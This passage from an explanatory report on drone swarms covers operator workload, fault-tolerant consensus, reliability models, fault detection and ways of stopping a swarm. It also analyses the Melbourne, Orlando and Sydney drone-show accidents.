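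The exercise does support the narrower claim that a trained developer with a prepared plan, a good dispatcher and a crew on the ground can direct a swarm of roughly this size for up to three hours and stay below the overload threshold most of the time. It is much weaker evidence that a firefighter who learned the interface a week earlier could do the same.

### When the size of the swarm changes

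Swarms shrink when drones fail or go home to charge, and grow when they return. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. The researchers recruited 34 people online for two studies. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

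In the first study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Compared with when the number had not changed, people tended to rate the workload the same or higher after a reduction of two, and the same or lower after an increase of two. In the second study, 18 people saw 8 to 24 drones, with changes of 4 to 16. Changes of four gave a similar pattern, but the differences in workload faded with changes of eight or more. By contrast, small changes hardly affected accuracy, while people did worse after large increases and better after large reductions.

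Hunt and colleagues call the first effect a "workload residue" and suggest that a large change resets the operator's mind. They report no tests of statistical significance, so some of the pattern may be chance. In their third hypothesis, they also predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level. The measured differences shrank instead, but they count this as support because they think the shock of a large jump overrides the smaller effects.

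A simpler possible explanation is that people use their previous answer as a starting point, which would produce the same pattern without any tiredness left over from the larger swarm. Someone who has just rated 12 drones as a 5 may find a clip of 10 drones much the same and answer 5 again. If the number drops from 24 to 8, the old answer clearly doesn't fit and the person judges afresh. However, some participants did describe lingering effort in their own words, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

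A seven-second clip can show how well people keep track of moving dots and how their ratings depend on what they saw just before, but not how two hours of supervision affect a person or how quickly someone responds to a problem after a long quiet spell. Nobody in the study gave an order or diagnosed a fault. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

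They nevertheless suggest that designers could add drones gradually and use larger changes to clear the lingering effects of earlier workload. Adding the flood drones in small groups seems harmless. On this evidence, removing a dozen search drones at once to refresh the operator seems hard to justify, because people in the study performed no worse after small reductions and the survivors on the roofs would have a fifth fewer drones looking for them.

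### Too little to do

An operator can also have too little work. If one person supervises ten flood drones that each need 90 seconds of help every two hours, the operator is busy 12.5 per cent of the time and gets a call about once every 12 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency can reduce people's awareness of the situation, and that recognising a problem may then take from seconds to minutes. If the operator takes three minutes to notice a call, the drone waits longer than the average of two minutes and 15 seconds for 60 drones with an alert operator.

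Adding vehicles would keep a bored operator busier, but the next gust could then overload them. It is better to give the operator useful work that can be dropped at any moment. In the flood, that might be checking pictures of streets the swarm has already searched. An alarm for each exception would also help, unless false alarms are so frequent that the operator starts to ignore them.

The OFFSET exercise provides little evidence about underload. None of its workload estimates fell to 25 or below, and the lowest was 28.7. But the method made low values less likely, because it added a fixed average for visual workload even when the commander had nothing to look at. The shifts were also full of breakdowns, new orders and questions from colleagues. Commanders could be stressed even when idle. During the last shift, while one commander was waiting for the other to start the plan, the estimated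 workload was only 36, but the commander rated their own stress at 67 out of 100.

### Why "one operator, N drones" is not one measure

The numbers in this field differ so much partly because they describe different jobs.

| Source | Vehicles per person | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| *Plan or not* | 1.66 or 2.30, calculated | Worked with a robot in search and rescue |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 4, simulated | Changed the plans of individual aircraft |
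| Olsen and Wood | About 8, simulated | Set goals for individual robots |
| Hunt and colleagues | Up to 24, simulated | Watched for one that vanished |
| Adams and colleagues | 103 during a shift, some simulated | Gave group orders and sorted out problems, with a crew |

A person who had to replan each OFFSET drone's route by hand would probably run out of time with only a handful of drones, as participants in the older experiments did, so the table should not be read as progress from two vehicles to a hundred.

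Manufacturers' figures need the same scrutiny. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reported that Raytheon's system let a single operator control 130 physical and 30 simulated drones at Fort Campbell. Adams and colleagues list the planned vehicles for 14 of their team's 20 shifts, and none has that combination. The only listed shift with more than 118 physical vehicles had 140 and two commanders. The contractor's figure may come from an unlisted shift or a different way of counting, but the workload results are not based on it. The U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* described technology that could let one service member operate hundreds of drones, which is a future possibility rather than a result of the exercise.

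Even with the same drones, radio and operator, a change in the task can greatly change how many vehicles one person can supervise. If each of the 60 flood drones sends one picture a minute and the operator looks at each for two seconds, viewing one minute's pictures takes two minutes. At that rate the operator can manage at most 30 drones and do nothing else. If software passes on only one picture in 20, viewing the pictures from all 60 drones takes six seconds of each minute.

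The support crew matters just as much. The OFFSET drones flew for 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. Even if each battery lasts 20 minutes, 60 drones in constant use need 180 fresh batteries an hour. If changing one takes a minute, that is full-time work for three people, not counting charging batteries or retrieving stranded drones. The flood swarm then has one operator for 60 drones but needs at least four people in all, or one for every 15 drones.

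## How a swarm monitors its own progress and faults

An operator who supervises 60 drones has no time to read 60 search logs. The swarm therefore needs self-monitoring, which means measuring its progress towards the global goal and looking for faults among its members. This is difficult because no member sees the whole operation. For example, a drone that has finished its own square has no direct evidence about a square at the other end of the district.

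*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) explains that simple robots often cannot tell when a task is complete, because they lack the necessary sensors or computing power, or see too little of their surroundings. Its example is robots that push pucks into a heap, which may eventually break up the heap and build another elsewhere if nobody switches them off.

### Agreeing on the share searched

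The flood drones can use the consensus rule to estimate how much of the district they have searched. Each drone starts with the percentage of its own square that it has searched, then repeatedly moves that number towards its neighbours' numbers. If drones A, B and C have searched 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their squares, all three numbers approach 50. If the squares are the same size, 50 per cent is also the share of their combined area that the drones have searched.

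The drones keep searching while they exchange numbers, so each one adds its new progress to its current number. If A searches another 6 per cent of its square, it adds 6, and the three settle at 52. As with the search heights, an exchange leaves the total unchanged unless a message is lost. Suppose A is at 20 and B at 50, and the step size is 0.25. If B receives A's number but A doesn't receive B's, B's number drops by 7.5 and A's stays the same, so the average of the three is 2.5 points too low from then on.

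One faulty drone can do far more damage. Suppose all 60 drones are in radio contact with one another and agree on 40 per cent when a software fault fixes one drone's number at 100. A drone that has finished its square may also start at 100, but its number then moves towards those of its neighbours, while the faulty drone's number stays at 100. With a step size of 1/60, the other 59 drones' numbers move a sixtieth of the remaining distance to 100 at every exchange. At one exchange a second, they reach 70 per cent after about 41 seconds and 99 per cent after about four minutes. To the operator, the swarm appears to be finishing quickly.

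### Discarding extreme values

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a repair that works without anyone knowing which member is faulty. The designer first chooses $F$, the number of faulty members the swarm should tolerate. At every exchange, each drone then does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
2. It discards the $F$ highest of those above its own value and the $F$ lowest of those below. If there are fewer than $F$ on one side, it discards all of them.
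3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose a drone at 40 per cent receives 30, 35, 38, 45 and 100, and $F$ is 1. It discards the 100 and the 30, then averages the rest with its own 40 to get 39.5. If it had kept all five values, the average would have been 48.

LeBlanc and colleagues prove that if no more than $F$ members are faulty, the working members' values always stay between the lowest and highest values they started with. But the members may never agree. Suppose each flood drone can reach only the drones in the squares next to its own, so that a drone at the river's edge has just one neighbour on the other bank. If $F$ is 1, and every drone on the western bank is at 20 per cent and every drone on the eastern bank is at 80, each drone at the river's edge discards the only value it receives from the other bank. The two banks stay at 20 and 80 forever, even though no drone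 is faulty, and the operator sees whichever figure comes from the nearer bank.

The network therefore needs enough direct links between its parts. For any two groups of drones that do not overlap, either every drone in one of the groups must have at least $F+1$ neighbours outside its own group, or at least $F+1$ drones across the two groups must have that many. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that, if each faulty member sends the same value to all its neighbours, the rule leads to agreement despite up to $F$ faulty members exactly when the network meets this condition. A network can have many links and still not meet it. In one of their examples, eight members form two groups of four, and one would have to remove five members to split the network. With $F$ at 2, the groups can still fail to agree, because each member has exactly two neighbours in the other group and discards both their values.

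The researchers know of no efficient way to check whether an arbitrary network meets the condition, but they show how to build one that does. To tolerate one faulty drone, a designer can start with three drones that are all in contact and give each additional drone links from at least three already in the network. Drones will break some of these links as they move, but the proof allows for this as long as the network meets the condition again at regular intervals. In a simulation with 14 members, one of them faulty, the other 13 still agreed when about half the links were missing in nine out of every ten steps, though it took longer.

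The rule has a more serious drawback for measuring progress. Suppose five working drones are all in contact, and $F$ is 1. Four have searched 90 per cent of their squares, but the fifth has managed only 5 per cent because of the wind. The true average is 73 per cent. The four discard the 5 and stay at 90, and the fifth drone's estimate rises to 90 as well. The swarm therefore reports 90 per cent, which hides the nearly unsearched square. Discarding extremes suits quantities on which working drones should nearly agree, such as a common search height, but the shares they have searched of different squares can differ widely even when every drone is working properly.

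A table would be simpler for 60 drones. Each drone could store all 60 shares, at one byte each, and pass on the newest entries. A drone stuck at 100 per cent would falsify only its own entry and shift the average by at most 1.7 points. The operator could also see the square at 5 per cent. Each drone would have to digitally sign its entry so that a faulty drone could not alter it while passing it on.

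### Making false reports expensive

*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes an experiment with a blockchain, a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of and no robot can alter on its own. Twenty-four small wheeled robots drove at random around a 1.9-metre-square floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the percentage of white tiles, which was 25. They accepted messages only from robots within about 10 centimetres.

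Submitting an estimate cost a robot 40 tokens. Once there were as many estimates as robots, a program on the blockchain rejected any that differed by more than 20 percentage points from the group's current estimate and averaged the rest. Robots with accepted estimates got their tokens back and shared those the others lost. If the program rejected 3 estimates out of 16, for example, each of the other 13 robots gained about 9 tokens. All robots also received a basic income, but at longer and longer intervals, so a robot that kept sending bad estimates could soon afford to submit very few.

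When nine of the 24 robots always reported 0 per cent, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average would have been about 9 points off. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, the median error stayed below 3 points. Faulty robots slowed the group down because it had to wait for more usable estimates.

The published rule does not fully explain this success. With nine robots at 0 and fifteen near 25, the first average is about 16. A report of 0 is less than 20 points from that average, so it should pass. The robots may have used a stricter limit than the paper gives, or some other detail may have mattered.

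Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if most robots are faulty and that more sophisticated faults could get around it. It also penalised two working robots in one long simulation. They sent poor estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor, and then earned considerably less than the others. New entries reached the blockchain at least 15 seconds apart, which is too slow for avoiding collisions.

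Every robot in this test measured the same floor, so an unusual answer was probably wrong. The flood drones search different squares, which makes the method a poor fit for their progress reports. It would be more useful when several drones have photographed the same street and disagree about whether anyone is there.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

A large swarm might be more reliable than a small one because it has more spare members. Winfield and Nembrini examined this for robots that stay together by radio, move towards a beacon and surround it. They considered six failures in one or a few robots: the motors, the radio, the obstacle sensors, the beacon sensor, the control software, or everything at once. They worked through the effect of each failure on five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect and nine had a minor one.

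The remaining six were serious, and all were caused by a robot that could no longer travel but still communicated. The others tried to stay in contact with it, which held the group back. A robot that failed completely did the least harm, because the others drove around it.

To see how this affects the best size for a swarm, Winfield and Nembrini tried a simple formula for reliability, the probability that the swarm works:

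$$R = (1 - p_1)^N - p_6^N$$

Here $N$ is the number of robots, $p_1$ is the probability that a robot's motors fail, and $p_6$ is the probability that the whole robot fails. If $p_1$ is 0.001 and $p_6$ is 0.1, the best swarm size is between three and four robots. At 60 robots, reliability falls to 94 per cent. The formula unrealistically assumes that one motor failure stops the whole swarm and that one working robot is enough for the task. Winfield and Nembrini attach a warning to the result but still conclude that swarms deserve to be called robust.

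Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, are more sceptical. They tested ten small robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. A single robot could detect only whether it was in the beacon's light or another robot's shadow, and the group needed at least five robots to move in the right direction. They made one or two robots fail and measured how long the others took to get clear of them, running each case ten times.

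| Failure | Average time to get clear (s) |
|---|---|
| A failed robot that does not slow the group (for comparison) | 328 |
| One robot fails completely | 387 |
| Two robots fail completely | 453 |
| One robot loses only its motors | 879 |
| Two robots lose only their motors | 1,279 |

The last figure understates the problem, because the group reached the beacon in only six of those ten runs. Working robots sometimes stayed behind with the broken ones.

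A larger group takes longer to get clear because it moves more slowly and has further to go. Bjerknes and Winfield calculate that the time grows in proportion to the number of robots, at 87.9 seconds per robot. They then assume that the group keeps working only if at least 90 per cent of its members survive that long. Its reliability is

$$R = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i} p^i (1-p)^{N-i}, \qquad p = e^{-t/M}$$

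where $k$ is 90 per cent of $N$, $t$ is the time to get clear, $M$ is the average time before a robot fails, and $p$ is the probability that a robot survives for the time $t$. They took $M$ to be eight hours, a figure from a two-year study of 13 other robots. With 40 robots, getting clear takes almost an hour. On average, 4.6 robots fail in that time but the group can lose only four, so its reliability is about 50 per cent. The same formula gives 97 per cent for 10 robots, 89 per cent for 20 and only 11 per cent for 60. If robots last 24 hours on average, the figure for 60 rises to 94 per cent.

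These percentages are extrapolated from experiments with ten robots, on the assumption that every failure is of the worst kind. They apply to groups whose members have to work together to get anything done. But most of the flood search is what Bjerknes and Winfield call parallel work, in which each robot could do the task alone, so a drone that can only hover does not hold back the other 59. The model is still a good reason to doubt the general belief that adding robots always makes a swarm more reliable.

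If a search drone falls into the water and goes silent, its neighbours take over its square. But a drone with mud on its lens is like the half-broken robot. It keeps flying, keeps its place in the schedule and marks streets as searched even though it couldn't see them clearly.

### Detecting faults in other members

A fault is easiest to detect when it stops a robot from signalling. *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, from the IRIDIA robotics laboratory in Brussels, describes robots that flash lights, inspired by synchronised fireflies, so that neighbours can spot a robot that has stopped working. The fading claims in the 2026 simulation of silent failures serve the same purpose by radio. Neither method detects the drone with the muddy lens, because it still sends the right signals.

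In a doctoral thesis, Millard has each robot run a small simulation of its neighbours and compare their predicted behaviour with their actual behaviour. A large difference counts as a fault. If a flood drone should have flown 50 metres east in the past five seconds but has moved only 5, its neighbours can detect this even if it reports no problem. This method does not detect the muddy lens, because that drone flies as it should. To find that fault, the swarm has to check the pictures, for instance by having two drones photograph the same roof and comparing the results.

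Once the swarm has found a partly broken member, it has to limit the damage. Bjerknes and Winfield expect this to be even harder than detection and suggest something like an immune system, in which working robots isolate the faulty one. Isolating a drone with a muddy lens can be simple, because it can fly home while its neighbours search its streets again.

### Squares photographed and people found

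Even an accurate progress figure measures only what someone told the drones to count. The flood operator wants to find everyone who is stranded, but the drones report how many squares they have photographed. That number is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the goal.

Suppose there are 200 people in the district, 20 of them in attics without windows, and the software recognises 80 per cent of the people a camera could see. After one complete search, the swarm reports 100 per cent coverage but has found only 144 people. If a second search has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each visible person the first one missed, the total rises to about 173. Further searches can bring the total up to 180 at most, because the cameras can't see into the attics.

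Optimizing the proxy can also make the search itself worse. If the drones climb from 60 metres to 120, each picture covers four times the area and the progress figure rises faster. But a person who spanned 25 pixels now spans about 12, so the software will probably miss more people. One remedy is to count a street as searched only if the pictures are sharp enough. Another is to place dummies on roofs before the search. If the drones find 15 out of 20, the operator has a rough idea of how many visible people they are missing.

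According to *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, people's goals are largely qualitative, while machines' goals have to be quantitative. This makes the yes-or-no rule hard to meet for the goals that matter most.

| Goal | Can the swarm test whether it is complete? |
|---|---|
| All drones are outside the helipad zone | Yes, if every drone reports an accurate position |
| Every street has a sharp picture taken since 14:00 | Yes, from the records |
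| The drones have found everyone who is stranded | No, although there is a true answer |
| The eastern bank needs no further searching | No, because it depends on what else the drones could be doing |

The third goal poses a clear yes-or-no question, but there is no way to test it because nobody has a list of who is stranded. The operator can decide only whether the evidence is good enough to stop. The fourth goal also requires a value judgment. Another hour of searching might find one more person on the eastern bank or five on the western bank. The swarm can supply these estimates, but a person should decide how much risk to accept for the people on each bank.

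### False alarms and pooled evidence

Checks that find faults also produce false alarms. Suppose each flood drone runs one check a minute and 1 per cent of the checks wrongly report a fault. Sixty drones run 3,600 checks an hour, which produce 36 false alarms. If the operator takes 90 seconds to investigate each one, false alarms take up 54 minutes of every hour. If there is also one real fault an hour, only one alarm in 37 is genuine, and the operator will soon get used to dismissing alarms.

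Requiring two failed checks in a row reduces the false alarms to about one every three hours but adds a minute's delay. This rate assumes the errors are independent. If low sun shines into a camera for ten minutes, the second check will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

The swarm can also pool evidence from several drones. Suppose five neighbours check each drone once a minute, and the swarm alerts the operator only if at least three of them report a fault. If each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, there is about one false alarm every 28 hours. When each neighbour has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a real fault, the swarm reports it 99 per cent of the time. But when each has only a 30 per cent chance, perhaps because few of them have a good view, the swarm reports it 16 per cent of the time, and a neighbour that saw the fault clearly may be outvoted.

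Pooling also fails when all the drones share a fault. If the recognition software misses people under grey blankets, all 60 drones will report that the roof is empty. If a bad correction shifts every drone's position by 30 metres, their positions relative to one another will still look right. To detect such faults, the swarm needs an external reference, such as a dummy under a grey blanket or a church tower whose position is known.

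The swarm should collect less evidence before calling the operator when a delay could do more harm. If one neighbouring drone reports that a drone above a crowded roof has a failing motor, the swarm should move that drone away and tell the operator at once. If a drone's lens may be muddy, the swarm can wait for a second drone to photograph the same street before calling the operator. Small oddities that affect neither safety nor the search can go on a list for the operator to read at a quiet moment.

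The alarm should also list the earlier results that are now in doubt. If the drone's last clear picture dates from 14:20 and the swarm detects the mud at 15:00, every street the drone marked as searched in those 40 minutes has to go back to "unsearched". Even if those streets cover half the drone's square, the progress figure for the whole district falls by less than one point. The operator is unlikely to notice such a small drop, so the streets need to change colour on the map.

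## Stopping a swarm, and two drone-show accidents

An alarm about a failing motor helps only if the operator can stop the drone. A wheeled robot can brake and stand still, but a drone falls if its motors stop, so it needs another way to respond. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, published in July 2025 about a drone-show accident in Melbourne, describes the usual options, each of which has its own danger. ("RPA" stands for remotely piloted aircraft.)

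| Order | What the drone does | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | Holds its place until the next order | Its position, battery charge and enough power to resist the wind | One of these runs out |
| Return | Flies back to the launch point | The same, plus a clear path | Drones collide on the way |
| Land at once | Descends where it is | Working motors | Water, traffic or people underneath |
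| Cut power | Falls | Only the order | Nobody controls where it lands |

The flood operator would usually order a hover first, because it is easy to reverse. Ordering a return is riskier for a group than for a single drone. The Melbourne drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, and the ATSB notes that ordering the whole swarm to return was likely to cause multiple collisions. The flood drones could return one at a time, but if one lands every ten seconds, the last of the 60 needs enough charge to fly for another ten minutes.

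Cutting power is a last resort. A drone flying at 10 metres a second, 60 metres up, would fall for about 3.5 seconds and travel another 35 metres forward, ignoring air resistance. Cutting power makes sense mainly when a drone is heading out of the area and doesn't respond to any other order.

### Getting the order to every drone

Suppose each drone has a 99 per cent chance of receiving a stop order. The chance that all 60 receive it is only

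$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$$

With 500 drones, the chance that one broadcast reaches them all is less than 1 per cent. The simplest remedy is to repeat the broadcast. If losses are independent, a second broadcast raises the chance of reaching all 60 drones from 55 to 99.4 per cent. On a network that loses 40 per cent of its messages, as in the flights by Phillips and colleagues, five broadcasts would have a 54 per cent chance of reaching all 60, and ten would have a 99.4 per cent chance.

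To show the operator that the order has arrived, each drone can send a confirmation whenever it receives the order, but the network loses some confirmations too. After ten broadcasts, all 60 drones have almost certainly received the order, but there is about a 50 per cent chance that the operator has no confirmation from at least one of them. Most of these silent drones have stopped, but on the screen they look the same as a drone with a broken radio, which may not have received the order.

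Repeating the order doesn't help a drone behind a tower block, because the building obstructs every broadcast. A neighbouring drone on the other side of the building may still reach it, so the drones can relay the order. If each drone repeats the order once a second on the same poor network, it takes about 23 seconds on average to cross the district from corner to corner along a single route. It probably takes less in practice, because the order can travel by several routes at once.

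A drone has to relay a stop order before it lands or cuts its power, or the drones behind it may never receive the order. Each drone also has to check the operator's digital signature, because a false stop order would spread through the whole swarm. The orders need numbers so that an old stop order still circulating doesn't halt the drones after the operator has restarted them.

### Authority that expires

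With broadcasts and relays, a drone that doesn't receive the stop command keeps flying. With expiring authority, each drone may continue only if it has received a renewal within a set time, such as the last 15 seconds. The operator can stop the swarm by no longer sending renewals, and a lost message makes a drone stop too early instead of too late.

Choosing the expiry time involves the same compromise as choosing how long to wait for a leader's heartbeat. A limit of 15 seconds keeps needless stops rare on a poor network, but a drone may keep flying for that long after the operator has decided to stop it. It is therefore better to send a stop order as well and keep the expiry as a backup.

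Drones can relay renewals too, but each renewal must carry the time the operator's station issued it. Otherwise, a group that had lost contact could keep flying by passing around the same old renewal. If the laptop sends renewals automatically, they show that the laptop is running but not that anyone is watching the swarm.

If someone jams the radio link, every drone's authority runs out within 15 seconds and the whole swarm stops. For most purposes this is better than having 60 drones that nobody can call back, but it lets anyone with a strong enough transmitter end the search. The damage depends on what the drones do next. If they all land at once, most of them will end up in the water. They could instead hover for a minute in case the link recovers, then fly home at different heights. But if the jammer also blocks satellite positioning, the drones may be unable to do either and may have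 to land where they are.

### Docklands, 14 July 2023

The Melbourne accident shows that a stop order can fail even when the drones receive it. A crew launched 500 drones from a wharf in the Docklands district for a ten-minute light show over the harbour. Of these, 427 ended up in the water, and divers recovered 236.

The drones weighed 725 grams each and could fly in winds of up to 8 metres a second. The wind had exceeded that limit during a test the night before, so the crew had only let ten drones hover briefly at 10 metres. On the day of the show, the forecast for an airport 11 kilometres away included gusts of 14 metres a second. The crew measured sustained winds of 5.5 to 7 metres a second on the ground, with gusts above the limit, and took the last reading 13 minutes before launch. The pilot pointed out that it would probably be windier at show height. The copilot replied that they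 only had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock.

The pilot had little time to think about this. The mast of a moored boat stood in the drones' way, so the show had to be moved, and the pilot had never used the software to do that. Working it out with a colleague on the phone took 18 of the last 30 minutes, although the ATSB estimates that someone familiar with the process and the site would have needed about five. The port authority had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes and refused a later slot. The client was waiting for a decision, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The copilot was senior to the pilot in the company but had flown only one show in the previous six months, so the pilot also did some of the copilot's work. The last item on the checklist was the pilot's confidence, and the pilot answered "terrified", but they still launched the show.

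| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command |
| 18:30:35 | The control station shows a wind speed of 9.9 metres a second |
| 18:30:42 | The copilot notices more than 50 drones out of position |
| 18:31:05 | The pilot warns people nearby that drones might fall on them |
| 18:31:11 | The drones set off for the show area, as programmed |
| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into others |
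| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders all the drones to hover, but the order fails |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every drone that is still connected |
| 18:32:24 | The pilot tells the copilot to cut the motors of a drone that is flying away |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The crew saw signs of trouble for about half a minute before the drones left the launch area. The drones did not need permission to leave, so the show would move out over the water unless somebody intervened. The first order to hover came 32 seconds later and failed because the pilot had not selected any drones to receive it. The five seconds lost to this mistake probably made little difference here, but a stop button should stop the whole swarm unless the operator chooses otherwise.

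By the time of the second order, many of the drones could no longer hover because the wind had risen from 8.3 to 18.5 metres a second in 40 seconds. The manufacturer's analysis found motors at full power and drones tilted by up to 53 degrees. At that angle, only 60 per cent of a drone's thrust points upwards, so it needs thrust of about 1.7 times its weight to hold its height. As most of the drones sank into the harbour, the screen still marked them "L" for loiter, the software's name for hovering, because the letter showed only which order a drone was following, not whether it could carry it out.

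When the copilot asked whether the drones could land, the pilot said they were offline and nobody could select them. Seven of the drones still in contact were continuing the show, and the pilot ordered them home. At least 11 drones had crossed the geofence. The software enforced the geofence by sending a drone home if it crossed and shutting off its motors if it stayed outside.

### The unused wind data

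The drones were measuring the wind throughout. A software update a few months earlier had added a readout to the top right corner of the control station's screen, showing the strongest wind any drone was encountering. Neither crew member knew about it, although at least one other pilot in the company did. The company had given no formal training on the new version, and the software didn't sound an alarm or flash when the wind passed the limit. The pilot told investigators they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed the reading.

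The crew could also have measured the wind at show height before launching. Since June, the company's wind plan had allowed crews to send up a single "weather drone" to do this. The ATSB considers it highly likely that such a drone would have met the same wind as the swarm. But the option was in an appendix to the event plan, not in the checklists the crew used, and both said they didn't know about the appendix. Another checklist called for a wind reading every five minutes in the last half hour "if the pilot has capacity", which allowed the pilot to skip readings at the busiest times.

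The ATSB recommended an alarm but does not count its absence among the causes, because nobody can tell whether it would have worked on a crew that didn't know about the readout. That seems a little lenient about the software, since an alarm is meant to reach people who are looking elsewhere. But the pilot already had dozens of error messages on the screen and might have missed one more.

The company has since added several points during the launch at which the crew decides whether to continue. It also now has a procedure for testing the wind at show height, according to *No trigger in key operational documents to use weather drone*, an ATSB page on the follow-up.

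If the drones had needed such a decision in 2023, the crew's hesitation would have kept them over the wharf, where the wind was weaker.

### Orlando, 21 December 2024

The Orlando accident happened in light wind and involved errors in the settings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the first official account in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The company Sky Elements had laid out 500 drones on a small peninsula in Lake Eola for a holiday show. About five did not accept the launch data. The crew had all 500 on the network about five minutes before the show. They restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still had problems. The systems on all the others showed green.

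The layers of drones rose unevenly at lift-off. The crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths, and the centre of the show was misaligned. As the drones moved to form the first picture, some of them collided and fell. One flew towards the audience and hit a child in the face and chest.

The show was also rotated by 7 degrees, which moves a point 100 metres from the pivot by 12 metres. According to the NTSB, the rotation put the geofence too close to the audience. The fence was set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard of 1 metre. This setting is apparently the gap between the planned show and the fence, so a larger value lets a stray drone get closer to the crowd before the fence takes effect.

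The NTSB's final report, published in September 2026, gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show over the actual launch site, according to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026). The centre was about 5 metres off, and this error and the wrong heading together moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The company had reduced its fence setting from 5 metres to 1 metre 12 days earlier, but the pilot had not updated the laptop.

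FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the drone that hit the child, a seven-year-old boy who needed open-heart surgery, was in the air for less than a minute. It climbed to 42 metres, hovered briefly, then came down, crossing the geofence on the way, and hit him at about 20 metres a second. A geofence that responds by sending a drone home or shutting off its motors can do little about one that is already falling.

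The pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the others finish. He told investigators that pausing the show took several steps and that, given the drones' flight paths and the need to recover them, continuing was safest for the audience. The remaining drones landed without further incident, though nobody knows how a pause would have gone. His reasoning is plausible for drones that can't avoid one another, but it also shows a weakness in the system, since a stop button is no use to a pilot who thinks stopping is more dangerous than continuing. A stop order would probably have come too late for the boy anyway. The pilot later said that another five or ten minutes with the checklist might have made the difference.

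FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* reported after the preliminary findings that the Federal Aviation Administration had suspended Sky Elements' permission to fly such shows. The company now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, an independent check of the show's settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings.

### One cause, many failures

In both accidents, people made the decisive error before launch, and it affected hundreds of drones at once. In Orlando, the laptop sent the fleet a wrong position. In Melbourne, a single decision to launch exposed all 500 drones to the same wind. The first visible signs of trouble came after take-off, when the crews had seconds to understand them.

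If failures were independent and each of 500 drones had a 1 per cent chance of failing, about five would fail in a typical show. The chance of 43 or more failing would be less than one in a trillion trillion.

A shared cause of failure also makes spare drones much less useful. Suppose the flood search can lose six of its 60 drones and still finish on time, and each drone has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing that afternoon. Seven or more would then fail about once in 400,000 afternoons. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a gust or a wrong file disables the whole swarm, the search is about 400 times as likely to miss its deadline. Adding ten more drones would lower the first risk but would not change the second.

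Checking that every drone has the same data doesn't reveal this kind of error. Shortly before launch, the Melbourne pilot verified that all 500 drones had received the show program, but that check didn't cover the wind. In Orlando, the systems showed green although the flight paths had not been sent. An external reference such as the church tower can reveal the error. The flood operator could send one drone to the tower before launching the rest, which would put only that drone at risk. If the map is rotated by 7 degrees and the tower is 100 metres from the pivot, the drone will arrive 12 metres away from the tower.

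A second pilot helps only if that person gets the facts independently. The Melbourne crew already had two people, and the copilot encouraged the launch. Measuring the heading with a compass may reveal a mistake that reading it off the same laptop would only confirm.

### Failsafes that put drones in the water

A shared cause may also explain the loss of 89 drones during a show at Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026, which the ATSB (2026) is investigating. The agency lists the data link among the accident's categories and expects to finish its report in the last quarter of the year. According to DroneXL (2026), 83 drones hit the water and six came down on the boardwalk. Nobody was hurt, but Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* quotes a witness who said a drone fell within metres of people he was with.

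In a statement quoted by Drone News Africa (2026), the operator, Skymagic, blamed a change in the radio environment after take-off, which it said had made the drones' positions less accurate and triggered failsafe landings. GB News' *Onlookers run for cover as drones nosedive into Sydney Harbour* reports that the authorities ruled out deliberate jamming. If Skymagic is right, many of the drones came down as designed, and the losses came from applying the same landing rule over a harbour.

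The pilot of an American Independence Day show gave a similar explanation in FLYING's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart*. His 200 drones were supposed to return to the launch point if they lost a signal, but 55 landed in a lake instead. He said they were still receiving commands but had lost satellite positioning, so they couldn't determine their location. This is his own account and isn't backed by an official investigation. It illustrates why a return order is a poor backup for lost positioning, since a drone needs its position to get home.

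### Stopping drones that react to one another

Show drones fly in choreographed formations and are not swarms in the sense used here. Each of the Melbourne drones followed a stored list of timed points and did not adjust to its neighbours. The accidents are therefore good evidence about setting up, warning and stopping large groups, but they provide no evidence about emergence.

Coordination could make stopping easier in some ways. Drones that detect one another might have avoided some of the collisions in Orlando, and ordering a whole group of them to return would be less dangerous. But coordination makes it harder to stop part of a swarm. If a helicopter is approaching the hospital, the flood operator might order the four nearest drones to land. If those drones go silent, their neighbours treat them as lost and move into their squares, filling the airspace the operator wanted to clear.

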